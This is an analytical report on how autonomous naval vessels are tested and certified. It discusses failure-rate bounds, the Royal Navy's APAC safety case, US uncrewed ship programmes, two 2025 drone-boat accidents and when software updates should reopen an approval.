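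Testers can also choose hard scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose that a dangerous type of crossing makes up one encounter in 1,000. If the vessel handles 300 of these crossings without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate for that type is 1 per cent, so such crossings would cause a failure in at most one encounter in 100,000 overall. Without selecting scenarios, testers might have needed 300,000 encounters to reach the same bound. But the calculation depends on knowing how common the crossing is, and it covers only the situations that someone thought to test, so testers still need separate evidence for ordinary encounters.

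Formal proof removes the need for sampling in the parts of a system it can cover. If engineers prove that the steering logic never turns the wrong way for a correctly identified ship, they do not need to test that logic thousands of times. Trials can then concentrate on whether the sensors identify ships correctly, since the proof is worth little if they often fail to.

A run-time monitor appears to reduce the testing needed even further, but this depends on showing that the monitor and the neural network fail independently. If the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 uses and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000, multiplying the two to get one accident in a million assumes this independence. Butler and Finelli studied a similar claim about back-up programs written by separate teams. They found no practical way to show that the programs would fail independently at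 the required level, because testing that assumption would take as long as testing the whole system. The same objection applies to a network and its monitor, especially if they share a sensor.

If the monitor is very simple, engineers can instead estimate the chance that it contains any fault. If they are 99 per cent sure that it has none, and the network errs once in 1,000 uses, the chance that both fail on a given use is about one in 100,000, provided that the monitor's inputs are sound. The 99 per cent is still a judgment, but a reviewer can check it against a short program and its proof.

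Prior evidence can reduce the testing needed, as it did for the Series 2000 engine. If an official accepted earlier service as equivalent to 20 clean voyages, only nine more would be needed to reach 29. Such credit is harder to justify for software, because the same program can receive quite different inputs in a new vessel or a new sea. A navigation system with years of clean service on ferries has probably never encountered a warship trying to confuse it.

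Human accident rates can help set the target. If qualified pilots had one accident in every 10,000 landings at unprepared sites, to use an invented figure, about 30,000 landings without an accident would show that a machine was no worse. That is a tenth of the number needed for a rate of one in 100,000. Finding the pilots' real rate would require counting their landings as well as their accidents, in conditions like those the machine will face.

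More frequent events are easier to compare. If experienced officers came closer than 2 miles in one simulated encounter in 20, 59 encounters in which the software never came that close would be enough to show that it did so less often. This fits well with Heistand and Payne's proposal to run officers and software through the same training simulators. The comparison would not show whether the software's rare mistakes were worse than an officer's.

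### Putting the evidence together

Since each method has a different weakness, researchers increasingly use several on the same system. Farrell and colleagues drew on 11 case studies in a report that grew out of a 2024 workshop. In one case study, a robot must check a person's gaze, hand position and grip before handing over a table leg. The researchers used formal verification, simulation and experiments, and checked the results of each against the others. A disagreement between the methods can reveal a mistake in a model or requirement that no single method would have exposed.

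This finds faults better than running more trials without a failure, but it does not produce a failure rate. Farrell and colleagues still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. An official may have a proof about the steering logic, 10,000 simulated encounters and one month of testing at sea. There is no agreed formula for combining them, so the official has to judge whether each piece of evidence makes up for what the others leave out.

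## Building the safety case: the Royal Navy's autonomous Pacific 24 boat

In October 2023 the Naval Authority Technical Group, the Ministry of Defence engineers who certify British naval vessels, approved a small Royal Navy boat to operate with nobody aboard. The certificate covered only experiments in limited areas, with the boat under remote control (Degree 3 on the IMO scale) rather than fully autonomous. In *Certifying for Operate Safely*, Baker and Balfour describe how the applicants built the safety case, the structured argument that the boat was safe for that use. Both are naval architects with experience at NavyX, the navy unit that experiments with autonomous vessels.

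The Autonomous Pacific 24, or APAC, is a conversion of the standard 7.5-metre inflatable boat that Royal Navy ships carry, according to Scott's *Autonomous APAC24 set for OPV trials*. BAE Systems developed it, and the defence publisher Janes traced its control system to a research project for which a subsidiary of L3Harris supplied navigation software meant to comply with the COLREGs. The Naval Authority already knew the hull and engine well, so the new questions were about the equipment and people that would replace the crew. APAC was one of the first boats the Authority had certified at Degree 3. The Authority's rules for such boats are goal-based, and nobody had fully worked out what evidence would show that a boat met the goals.

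### Who argues what

In a British safety case, each claim rests on further claims and ultimately on evidence, according to the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03 DMR Regulatory Terms and Definitions* (2025). The top claim, that the vessel is safe, divides into "safe to operate" and "operated safely". The Australian Department of Defence's *Introduction to the Defence Seaworthiness Program* (2026) uses the same two phrases.

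For a crewed vessel, different parties argue the two halves of the safety case. The platform authority, the ministry's technical authority for a ship, shows that the vessel is safe to operate. The Royal Navy, as the operating organisation, shows that its people will operate it safely.

This division stops working when no one is aboard to keep a lookout. On an ordinary Pacific 24 the coxswain keeps the lookout, and the navy can cite the coxswain's training as evidence. Under remote control, the lookout depends partly on whether a camera shows a kayak and partly on whether a distant operator notices it. If software detected the kayak and turned the boat, the lookout would depend almost entirely on equipment, and the platform authority would have to provide most of the evidence.

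Baker and Balfour report that this shift happened with APAC at Degree 3, when the platform authority had to cover the risk to third parties, meaning people with no connection to the boat. The navy's half of the argument had covered that risk at Degrees 1 and 2. They think the platform authority should show that the system behaves predictably, that operators can see enough of what is around the boat, and that fail-safes will stop the boat if it runs away. The operating organisation should remain responsible for any harm to outsiders.

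That division is sensible while an operator is steering. It would be harder to defend at Degree 4, where the software would steer the boat, even though the navy could still choose where it operated. Better training for the navy's operators would not correct a steering error in the software.

### What went into the file

| Part of the file | Purpose | What changed for APAC |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of use | States what the boat will and will not do | Limited the boat to experiments with autonomous systems in a set area |
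| Operating procedures and crewing policy | Explain how people run the boat and how many it needs | Became almost a single document, with requirements that depend on the degree of autonomy |
| Hazard log | Lists possible accidents and the controls against them | Shifted attention from the crew to third parties |
| Class certificates | Give an independent check of design and construction | Included one for an ordinary workboat and one for uncrewed systems |
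| Safety and environmental case report | Brings the claims and evidence together | Needed far more evidence on cyber security |
| Demonstrations | Show regulators how the boat behaves | Had no fixed pass criteria for the regulators |

Baker and Balfour object to how narrow the concept of use had to be. They contrast it with the concept of use for a Type 23 frigate, which allows the ship to carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots, in any sea state, on military operations in general. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the frigate is an established warship and APAC was an experiment. An ordinary crewed Pacific 24 would be a better comparison, but they do not describe its certificate.

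A narrow concept of use also saves work. *Safety of Autonomous Shipping* (James, Chaplow and Palmer, 2022) gives the example of a small, slow craft under supervision. Its propulsion and steering may not need a high level of assurance, because the craft can't become a hazard and its operators can recover it quickly. James, Chaplow and Palmer work for Lloyd's Register and were surprised by how many projects came to them without a clear concept of operations.

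The case report for an uncrewed boat must show that the boat can keep intruders out of its systems and prevent a hostile takeover, and that somebody can make it harmless if a takeover succeeds. Baker and Balfour point out that the naval architects and marine engineers who usually assemble these reports know little about cyber security, so project teams will need specialists.

The last of these requirements limits how engineers can build the emergency stop. If the stop command uses the same radio channel as the steering commands, an intruder who controls that channel may be able to block it. James and colleagues therefore emphasise having several different means of communication and stopping, and warn that duplicate equipment may share a single fault. If the boat stops whenever it loses its link, an enemy could also stop it by jamming the radio. Stopping may be acceptable in a trial off Portsmouth,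 but the navy would probably need a different response to a lost link in wartime.

### One hazard, from cause to consequence

A hazard log starts with a panel of qualified people who try to identify every credible way the system could cause harm. The result is often drawn as a bow-tie diagram, with causes leading into a hazard from the left and possible accidents leading out of it to the right. Controls on the left make the hazard less likely, and those on the right make an accident less likely or less severe.

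The table below applies this structure to a collision between APAC and an imaginary yacht. The main controls in the table come from Baker and Balfour: the emergency stop, the geofence (a boundary that the control system should not let the boat cross) and clear water.

| Stage | What happens | Control | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The radio link fails | The emergency stop switches off the boat's automation | Platform authority |
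| Cause | The boat heads out of the trial area | The geofence keeps it inside | Platform authority |
| Cause | The operator does not notice a yacht | Adequate cameras and a trained operator | Both |
| Hazard | The boat is moving near the yacht without effective control | The operator triggers the emergency stop | The platform authority provides the stop, and the navy provides the operator |
| Accident | The boat hits the yacht | Clear water, so that no yacht is there to hit | Royal Navy |
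| Consequence | People on the yacht are hurt, both boats are damaged and fuel may spill | A lower speed limit near other people | Royal Navy |

Nobody is aboard APAC, so anyone it could hurt is a third party. Baker and Balfour say that nobody had scrutinised the risk to third parties when the same type of boat had a crew. They argue that design can reduce this risk only so far, and that only operating procedures can make an accident less likely. The second claim is too strong, since an emergency stop or a better camera also makes a collision less likely, but they are right that the boat's own controls are not enough. A geofence keeps APAC inside the trial area, but other boats can still enter, so the navy has to watch the water and halt the trial if one does.

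The emergency stop can prevent a collision only if the operator spots the hazard early enough and the command arrives quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that APAC is doing 20 knots towards a yacht that is approaching at 10 knots. The operator takes four seconds to recognise the yacht and react, and the command takes another second to arrive. In those five seconds the boats close by about 77 metres. If APAC then needs ten seconds to stop, it travels another 51 metres, and the yacht covers the same distance. The operator must therefore spot the yacht at least 180 metres away, perhaps on a camera covered in spray. If the signal is delayed by another two seconds, the distance rises to about 210 metres.

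The panel has to decide whether the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". The Defence Maritime Regulator defines this as the point where reducing the risk further would cost disproportionately more than the reduction is worth. The cost includes lost military capability as well as money, so the navy can argue within the safety case itself that a restriction makes the boat useless.

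Baker and Balfour would prefer to borrow from British rules for military drones, which make the danger to "uninvolved persons" part of the operator's case. Those rules cover the drone's mass, size and speed, the quality of training, how many people are at risk and for how long. The same factors would suit a small boat, but a boat leaving harbour has to share the channel, whereas a drone operator can often choose a route over empty ground.

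### A certificate for half the case

APAC received its Lloyd's Register certificate for uncrewed systems in February 2023, eight months before the Naval Authority's decision. BAE Systems' *Autonomous RIB awarded Lloyd’s Register Unmanned Marine Systems Certification* (2023) describes the certificate as the first for an uncrewed military vessel. Baker and Balfour complain that this type of certificate mainly covers basic functions, such as whether the boat starts and stops when told to, but not how far it travels before stopping or how far away it can positively identify another object. They say many naval certification bodies would therefore not accept it as significant evidence.

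Lloyd's Register's *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) partly supports them. It requires more than the ability to start and stop. The vessel must detect others nearby, by day and night and in all weathers, track their speed and direction, and act to avoid a collision. Operators must have an independent emergency control that puts the vessel into a safe state, and the vessel must enter a safe state automatically if it goes beyond its operating range. But the code sets no distance for any of these requirements, which are deliberately qualitative. Each developer submits a plan showing how a particular vessel will meet them.

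A developer and Lloyd's Register could agree on stopping and detection distances in that plan. The Naval Authority would then need to see the plan and the test results, because the certificate alone would not show which distances the testers had used. Lloyd's Register's *BAE autonomous RIB awarded LR UMS certification* announces APAC's certificate but gives no stopping or detection distances.

The certificate was also never meant to cover the whole safety case. James and colleagues say the code covers safe design and leaves safe operation to a separate industry code of practice. The design code does not address operators' training or qualifications. By 2022 most of the craft certified under it were remotely controlled or closely supervised, and independent emergency stops had let Lloyd's Register avoid some of the harder questions about autonomy. Lloyd's Register then had no formal process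 for verifying machine learning, so developers could not use machine learning in safety-critical systems.

James and colleagues also found faults that an emergency stop does not fix. Some software came from laboratory experiments, and developers may have tested it only in good weather with sensors in good condition. Some collision-avoidance algorithms lacked proper input from skilled navigators. If the design leaves a risk uncontrolled, the developer has to pass it on to the operator in terms the operator can understand. The safety case then depends on whether the operator responds "as the designer assumed", which a certificate for the boat's design does not establish.

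### Trials without a pass mark

The APAC team set success criteria for its own demonstrations. According to Baker and Balfour, the regulators who watched had no specific criteria for deciding whether the boat was safe to operate or could be operated safely. The team therefore couldn't know in advance how much it would have to demonstrate to satisfy them.

This is their most persuasive complaint. Regulators need some freedom to react to what they see, but they could have agreed beforehand on, say, a maximum stopping distance and a minimum range for recognising a small craft. Baker and Balfour ask for minimum benchmarks that depend on a vessel's size and purpose, not for rules that replace engineering judgment. They note that crewed ships also receive concessions when they are safe but do not comply with every rule. Even with such benchmarks, a few successful demonstrations would reveal little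 about rare failures.

A small boat is cheap enough for the team to repeat a trial until the certifying body is satisfied. For a large uncrewed ship, Baker and Balfour recommend running hundreds or thousands of simulated trials chosen by the certifying body and using the results to decide which to repeat at sea. They do not expect simulation to be sufficient by itself, because a simulator cannot fully reproduce the disorder of the real sea.

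They would also use simulation to replace some of the training and assessment that a ship's company receives from Flag Officer Sea Training, the navy's organisation for preparing crews. Assessors can still examine the operator of a remotely controlled boat, and the Ministry of Defence plans to assure remote operators' competence through its existing sea training certification scheme. But if a vessel makes its own decisions, assessors can examine only the machine.

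### Supervisors who may not be ready

APAC's procedures for Degree 2 require somebody aboard who can press the emergency stop and drive the boat, and a second person in case the first falls overboard or is injured. The navy therefore puts two people at risk to supervise a boat intended to keep people out of danger. The Degree 3 certificate removed that requirement for approved experiments, but Baker and Balfour argue that procedures still prevent true Degree 4 operation, because somebody is nearly always overseeing the vessel. They cite a US Navy uncrewed ship that travelled 4,421 nautical miles, 98 per cent of it autonomously, with accommodation for six crew. They accept that the ship's experimental status may explain the crew.

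Baker and Balfour's stronger objection is that supervisors may not be able to step in when needed. They cite three papers by Chan and colleagues from 2022 and 2023 on seafarers' awareness of their surroundings and attitudes to automation, and conclude from them that people who supervise instead of operating can behave differently, lose practical experience and become complacent.

This is a good reason not to count a supervisor as a complete safeguard, but it is not a reason to remove the supervisor. A supervisor who intervenes successfully half the time still prevents some accidents. If supervisors are less reliable than regulators have assumed, the software has to be more reliable to reach the same level of safety, and regulators should ask for more evidence about it. The research therefore weakens Baker and Balfour's complaint that regulators ask for too much. It also supports testing supervisors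 under realistic conditions, including long periods when nothing happens.

### Do uncrewed boats face a higher standard?

Baker and Balfour ask whether a lack of trust has led regulators to hold autonomous vessels to a higher standard than crewed ones, and answer that naval certification bodies require "a far higher level of evidence" before allowing the same operations. They had an interest in the answer, because their team had to obtain the certificate. They don't compare APAC's file with that of a crewed Pacific 24, or say how many trials or hours of work each required.

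Requiring more evidence of safety is different from requiring a higher standard of safety. Regulators might want crewed and uncrewed boats to have the same accident rate but need much more evidence for the uncrewed ones, because they know less about them. Baker and Balfour say that codes for crewed vessels draw on hundreds of years of operation and thousands of safety incidents, and that uncrewed vessels have no such history. A regulator who asked for the same amount of new evidence for both would be less certain about the uncrewed boat.

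Official British policy is that an uncrewed vessel should be equivalent to a crewed one. Bain, of the Naval Authority, reports that designers have had to add many sensors to give a remote operator the awareness that a coxswain gets from sitting on the bridge. The sensors are meant only to replace the awareness lost by removing the coxswain, although they and the evidence that they work can look like an additional demand.

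In some respects, the standard for an uncrewed vessel can be lower. Bain says that where there is no risk to life, designers may be able to use a lighter structure, or fill a compartment with air too low in oxygen for a fire to burn easily. Baker and Balfour want regulators to accept more risk to experimental boats in controlled areas. That is reasonable if the only likely loss is the boat. But people on a passing yacht have not agreed to any risk, so their safety has to be judged separately.

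Their best evidence for a double standard is the risk to third parties, because a crewed Pacific 24 can hit a yacht too. The navy could reply that it had always controlled this risk through the coxswain's training, and that the platform authority had to address it only after the coxswain was removed. But if regulators accept a coxswain's qualification without asking how often qualified coxswains have near misses, and then expect a machine to show that it has almost none, the machine does face a higher standard. The navy could test this by putting ordinary coxswains and remote operators through the same encounters, much as Heistand and Payne propose for ship handlers and software. The published evidence shows that APAC had to provide more proof, but not that it had to be safer.

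### The rules and the boat since 2023

Bain tells developers not to fear the regulator. He describes "sandboxes" in which they can discuss ideas without repercussions and work under somewhat relaxed rules while they manage the risk. He says these discussions sometimes reveal a healthy safety culture and sometimes a lack of one, which is a reason for regulators not to rely on a developer's confidence. He acknowledges that small companies can struggle with the amount of paperwork.

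The requirements have become more specific since APAC received its certificate. In 2024 the Naval Authority issued notices on the integrity of safety software and on the organisations that may assess vessels in simulation. A guide to certifying autonomous vessels was still in development in August 2024, but by June 2025 Bain was listing it among the documents developers should start with. The distances in his routes to Degree 4 partly meet the request for benchmarks.

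Other parts of the rules remain unfinished. According to the Defence Maritime Regulator's *Defence maritime regulations*, a new edition took effect on 1 January 2026 and is meant to achieve outcomes at least as good as those under civil law. The entry for "autonomy" in the regulator's list of definitions from two months earlier still contains a drafting note about whether to give its source.

APAC returned to sea for a week of trials in November 2024 (Royal Navy, 2024). From a console aboard the experimental ship XV Patrick Blackett, a Royal Marine controlled the empty boat through rough seas, snow and Portsmouth Harbour, where it passed ferries, warships and private boats. In the tests the navy called autonomous, the boat followed pre-programmed manoeuvres, which is closer to automation. In its announcement, the navy did not say whether the Naval Authority had extended the 2023 certificate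 to cover the harbour.

The Royal Navy's *Sailors take control of crewless autonomous boat in latest trials* (2021) describes two sailors on a beach in Gosport remotely controlling another boat, MADFOX, in the same stretch of water three years before the 2024 trials, although the navy called the later trials a first in UK waters. Commander Michael Hutchinson, commanding officer of XV Patrick Blackett, said the 2024 trials and experiments would develop APAC's standard operating procedures, so the navy was still working on its own half of the safety argument more than a year after the certificate was issued.

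## Operating under limited permission before a standard exists

Armed forces already operate autonomous systems that no standard covers. They limit permission to use these systems, for instance to one area or to experiments, as the Naval Authority did for the Autonomous Pacific 24. US naval aviation does this formally through the interim flight clearance. The US Navy's uncrewed ships have gone to sea as prototypes and, since 2026, in a competition where a successful sea test can lead directly to a production order.

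### Interim and permanent clearance

Costello and Adams explain that an interim flight clearance comes with several precautions and is not intended for general fleet use. The precautions depend on the aircraft, but they might include flying only over an empty range, in good weather, with an engineer ready to end the test. A permanent clearance allows operations with few such precautions.

Each restriction on an interim clearance makes up for something officials don't know. If nobody knows how an aircraft will behave near other traffic, keeping traffic away makes the question less urgent, but the flights then provide no evidence about it. Because interim flights tend to take place in easy conditions, they produce little of the evidence about hard conditions that a permanent clearance requires.

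In 2006, NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed that an aircraft could refuel in flight with little human involvement. In 2015, the experimental X-47B jet took fuel from a tanker in flight. Both projects flew under interim clearances. The X-47B's success was called the first autonomous aerial refuelling, although its test team had kept the aircraft deterministic to simplify certification.

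These flights showed that the manoeuvre was possible, but not what a fleet squadron would need to do it routinely. At the refuelling summit in 2021, six years after the X-47B's flights, engineers were still looking for a route to a permanent clearance. This was probably because much of the safety came from the conditions attached to the earlier clearances, so the flights revealed little about how safe the aircraft would be without them. Costello and Adams do not name the official who accepted the remaining risk.

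### Accepting a shortfall

If a neural network guides an aircraft's probe towards a tanker, an error could destroy both aircraft. For such software, *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's system safety standard, calls for an analysis of the code, which engineers can't do in the usual way for a neural network. A military official with enough authority can accept the missing analysis as a recorded risk. In civil certification, software with the same gap would miss its required assurance level, and the aircraft might get no certificate, however useful it would be.

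Civil regulators can still permit trials, as the FAA did for the self-landing AACUS helicopter with a qualified pilot aboard. Unlike them, a military authority can also accept the shortfall for ordinary service after the trials.

This flexibility is useful, but it lets officials accept risks that no one has measured. If the engineers have left out an analysis because no method exists, the official may not know whether the chance of losing an aircraft is one in 10,000 or one in 50. The official can still limit the harm by keeping people away from the aircraft, which is much easier over a test range than over a shipping lane.

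### From six berths to none

The US Navy learned to operate large uncrewed ships with two sets of prototypes, Sea Hunter and Overlord. An Overlord vessel made the 4,421-nautical-mile voyage that Baker and Balfour cite, 98 per cent of it autonomously. The ship had accommodation for six people, and anyone aboard could have stepped in, so the voyage is evidence about a ship with a human on the loop.

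The other 2 per cent comes to about 88 miles, or nine hours at 10 knots. An official would need to know where those miles were, because people did the hardest parts of the voyage if the crew took over to enter harbour and avoid other ships, whereas the software may have done nearly all the important work if they took over in mid-ocean to check an engine. A count of the interventions, with the reason for each, would be much more informative than a share of the distance, because most of any long passage is empty water.

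DARPA's Defiant is a 180-foot, 240-tonne ship built with no provision for people aboard and designed to spend up to a year at sea without human intervention. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* is a running log of the ship's trials.

| Date | What Defiant did |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Builders completed the ship |
| September 2025 | Sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days, from Washington State to Port Hueneme, California |
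| September 2025 | Took on water through a refuelling rig with nobody aboard, entered and left harbour, and docked several times under its own control |
| Late September 2025 | Completed another 1,000 nautical miles of autonomous open-ocean sailing and reached Long Beach |
| Winter 2025–26 | Received engineering changes to make it more reliable and robust |
| February–March 2026 | Returned to sea, then began final acceptance trials of improved software for perception, navigation and machinery control |

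The harbour work is the most useful part of this record for a certifying official, because a vessel can cover a high percentage of its miles autonomously and still need people to dock it or take it out of port. There is less evidence of endurance. The first passage, at an average of about 9 knots, took five days, a small fraction of the planned year. Greg Avicola, who manages the programme, expected reliability to become the hardest problem once nobody was aboard to make repairs.

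Some of the machinery evidence may also become outdated. Naval Technology reports that Hyliion received a contract in May 2026 to install and test a new type of generator on Defiant. The hours the ship ran on its earlier equipment would provide little evidence about the new generator.

DARPA's log does not record who approved the voyages, or whether people on another ship or ashore could override the software. Removing the berths takes the crew off the ship, but a person elsewhere could still be in the loop.

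### Two accidents off California

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a small drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone boat's engine started. The drone boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports a preliminary finding from the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on. The test team stopped work for a safety review and began adding safety procedures. The Navy command did not answer when asked whether the order came from a person or a technical fault. The finding is incomplete without that answer, because more training might prevent a human error but would not prevent a faulty message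 between two computers.

The second accident happened in July, during a Navy test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and identified the builders as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Four people familiar with the June accident told Reuters that the vessel under tow was also a BlackSea boat.

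A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The Pentagon did not say whether L3Harris's software had contributed, and the company said it stood behind its product.

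Avoiding either accident did not require difficult seamanship. In the COLREG protocol that Costello and Xu wrote, a stationary boat dead ahead is an easy case, since the predicted closest approach is zero and the moving boat has to turn. If Reuters' source is right, the weakness was in the connections between products from different companies. A builder can have good evidence that its boat works, and a software firm can have good evidence that its navigation program works, when neither has shown what happens if a message between the two products is late or wrong.

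The towing accident also shows how a hazard can fall outside the task under study. A team that analyses how a boat avoids traffic may not consider the hazards of an idle boat. A physical lock on the engine during towing would have been a simpler protection than better autonomy.

Published accounts name no official who accepted the risk of either test. Without that name, an outsider can't tell whether somebody had judged an unexpected engine start unlikely or nobody had considered it.

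### A marketplace with a test at sea

In March 2026, eight months after the collision, the Navy changed how it buys medium USVs. It cancelled the Modular Attack Surface Craft competition and opened a marketplace for vessels that carry swappable payloads in containers (DefenseScoop, 2026). *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, the Navy's statement to the Senate on 21 April, explained the change (Gassler and Trinque, 2026). The office of Rebecca Gassler, the Navy's acquisition executive for robotic systems, had concluded that industry's investment and technology were far enough along to skip further government-funded prototypes. A company that completed a demonstration at sea could receive production work without another competition.

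TWZ's *Navy's Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* reports that the entry requirements included a range of at least 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with 25 tonnes of payload, in waves of four to eight feet. Covering 2,500 nautical miles at that speed takes 100 hours. The Navy chose seven companies from more than two dozen submissions, and testing began in June. The U.S. Navy (2026) announced that each company that passed would receive $15 million and become eligible for production.

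The tests assessed three core capabilities, among other things. Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026) lists them as:

- seeing and understanding the surrounding sea
- navigating autonomously in line with the COLREGs
- completing a long-duration mission

These are sensible subjects for a test, and the second deals directly with the work of a captain. But the published list does not include pass criteria, such as how many ships each vessel had to meet, how close it could come to them, or how often a person could step in. Those criteria may be in the solicitation's separate test plan, which the Navy updated in April 2026, according to G2Xchange (2026). A summary by the contracting-data company Govly lists test planning and execution among the services the Navy wanted, which suggests that bidders had a part in testing their own vessels.

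The Navy announced the results at the end of September.

| Company | Result |
|---|---|
| Galliano Marine Services | Production agreement for 10 vessels |
| HII | Production agreement for 10 vessels |
| Saronic Technologies | Production agreement for 10 vessels |
| Leidos | $15 million for completing the prototype project |
| PacMar Technologies | $15 million for completing the prototype project |
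| Sea Machines | $15 million for completing the prototype project |
| Birdon | Not mentioned in reports of the awards |

The 30 vessels will cost an average of $40 million each, and the first are due before the end of September 2027. The other three companies that completed the tests remain eligible for later production agreements across the Defense Department (Harper, 2026, *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M*).

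The campaign lasted about four months. Suppose, generously, that one vessel spent all 120 days at sea, met five ships a day and handled every encounter correctly. Those 600 encounters would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that it mishandles fewer than one in 200. The real tests were probably much shorter. They could have shown that the vessels work and would have exposed a badly designed one, but they could not have shown that serious mistakes are rare.

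The Navy excluded the manufacturer Saildrone before the sea tests. In October 2026, Judge Philip Hadji of the US Court of Federal Claims found that the Navy had treated Saildrone's proposal differently from others, and he ordered a new evaluation using the same entry criteria the Navy had applied to other competitors. Until that evaluation is complete, the Navy may commit no more than $1.5 billion of the programme's $2.1 billion to production, according to The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Wins Court Challenge to USN's New Procurement Evaluation Program*. At the announced average price, 30 vessels would cost $1.2 billion, so the limit appears to leave room for them. The ruling concerned fair competition, not safety, but a certifying official who wanted to use the competition's records as evidence would need to know that the Navy had held every vessel to the same criteria.

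### One word about certification

Gassler and Trinque use the word "certification" once in their Senate statement, when they say that the uncrewed force will follow the Navy's standard cycle of "maintenance, training, certification, deployment, and sustainment". On a crewed ship, the certification step largely examines whether the captain and crew can do their jobs. Gassler and Trinque don't explain what the Navy would examine on a ship whose software does those jobs, or who would sign the certificate.

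The Navy could perhaps certify the people in its uncrewed vessel squadrons, who prepare and supervise the ships. This would be worth doing but would cover only the decisions those people make. The statement also says that crewed ships will "assure command and control" of uncrewed systems in the most difficult combat conditions. That implies a human on the loop when an enemy is most likely to be jamming the link.

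Gassler and Trinque write that crewed frigates will take missions that need people, while medium USVs can accept a "higher Acceptable Level of Risk". Being able to risk losing a ship without risking a crew is one of the best reasons to build uncrewed vessels, but it does not justify a greater risk to a fishing boat on the route. An official using a single "acceptable level" could easily confuse the two risks and would do better to accept them separately, with one limit for losing the ship and a much stricter one for harming people outside it.

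The Navy is also considering vessels that contractors operate, and in some cases own. If such a vessel hit a yacht, the company might be responsible for its software and upkeep, and the Navy for where it sent the vessel. The statement does not say which of them would accept the risk beforehand. Accepting it in writing would at least make them settle the question before an accident.

### When an update should reopen approval

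An approval covers one version of the software, and developers may produce a new version every few weeks. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a new senior review after a substantial change to the algorithms. That directive doesn't apply to an unarmed ship, but somebody still has to decide which software changes require a new approval.

The amount of code that changes is a poor guide to whether an update affects the approved limits. If engineers reduce the passing distance in a USV's safety monitor from 2 miles to 1, they change only one number, but that number is a limit the official approved. They could rewrite thousands of lines of the route planner to save fuel, and the ship would still keep the approved distance as long as the monitor checked every course.

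It makes more sense to ask which evidence a change undermines. For a hypothetical USV with a camera network, a planner and a monitor, the answers might look like this:

| Change | What it undermines | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A planner that saves fuel, with the same monitor | Evidence of how well the ship does its job | Repeat the standard tests, and check that the monitor does not have to intervene more often |
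| A network retrained to see better at dusk | Evidence that the ship detects other vessels | Repeat the detection tests, including those in daylight, and have the official review the results |
| A shorter passing distance in the monitor | The clearance envelope itself | Reopen the approval |
| A new radar, or a new link between the boat and its software | Evidence about the system as a whole | Test the whole system again and reopen the hazard log |
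| The same software in busier waters | The assumption that the tests resembled the task | Reopen the approval, with evidence from heavy traffic |

Retraining needs particular care, because a network that improves on new images can get worse at ones it used to handle. The last row involves no software change, so an official who watched only for new versions would miss it.

Defiant's winter refit is a reasonable example of retesting. DARPA changed the perception and navigation software, which weakened some of the evidence from the autumn voyages, and then ran acceptance trials. The log does not include the criteria for those trials.

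Frequent updates also make it hard to build a record. Showing that software mishandles fewer than one encounter in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. At five encounters a day, a single vessel would need 600 days, and ten vessels running identical software would need 60. If the developer issued a new version every month and the count restarted each time, even ten vessels would never reach 3,000. Officials therefore have to carry some evidence over from one version to the next, and they need a reason for doing so, such as that the monitor has not changed.

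The Navy's answer has been to standardise how developers build and update autonomy. Pete Small, then its programme manager for unmanned maritime systems, described a process with six "phases" in Seapower's *Navy Implements New Process to Standardize Development of Autonomous Unmanned Systems*. They are closer to six components than to steps in a sequence:

- A "software factory" rapidly develops, tests and certifies autonomy software.
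- Automated tools and shared standards help programmes to build software securely and deploy it.
- Groups of specialists identify gaps in autonomy and set requirements and performance measures.
- Common control software standardises how people plan for and control different vehicles.
- A common architecture standardises the interfaces between parts of the autonomy system.
- Shared data supports the development of AI.

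Small considered the Rapid Autonomy Integration Lab central to making the vessels easy to upgrade and able to work together. Such a lab can run a new version of the software through the old tests before anyone loads it on a ship. Standard interfaces should also help with the type of fault Reuters' source described, because each company can test against the same published interface.

This covers how an update is engineered better than how it is approved. Seapower describes the software that leaves the factory as "certified" but gives no rule for when a new version must go back to whoever approved the vessel. An updated program can pass every old test and still act in a way the approving official would not have accepted. The specialist groups' performance measures could provide the missing rule if the Navy stated how far a result may fall before the approval lapses.

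### A licence that grows

Adaptive software keeps learning in service, so it may have no fixed version to approve. One proposal is to license such systems in stages, as a navy does with helicopter pilots. A pilot flies as second pilot before becoming an aircraft commander, and the squadron adds responsibilities as its trust in the pilot grows.

An uncrewed surface vessel might start on a closed range with an escort boat. It could then cross open ocean under remote supervision, later do so without a communications link, and finally enter coastal traffic. At each stage, the licence would specify where the vessel may go, what evidence is needed to move to the next stage, and when the permission expires. The official would make several small decisions instead of one large one, and could reverse any of them.

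The plan has a weakness at every step, because the evidence always comes from easier conditions than the next licence would allow. A thousand quiet days in mid-ocean are poor evidence that the software can handle the Strait of Dover. Pilots deal with this problem by practising the harder task with an instructor beside them. Similarly, software could steer in real traffic while a qualified officer stands ready to take over, or record what it would have done while the officer steers. Recording is safer, but it can't show how other ships would have responded to the software's manoeuvres.

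Learning creates a second difficulty. A commanding officer can rely on a pilot who has just learned to land in dust to still know how to land on a runway. A neural network can lose old skills as it learns new ones, so a system licensed in March may have lost some of its original ability by June. The obvious remedy is to let the vessel collect data at sea but change its software only ashore, where testers can examine each new version. The system would then be a series of fixed versions that an official could approve one at a time, rather than a system that adapts in service. This is probably the only form of staged licensing that current methods can support.

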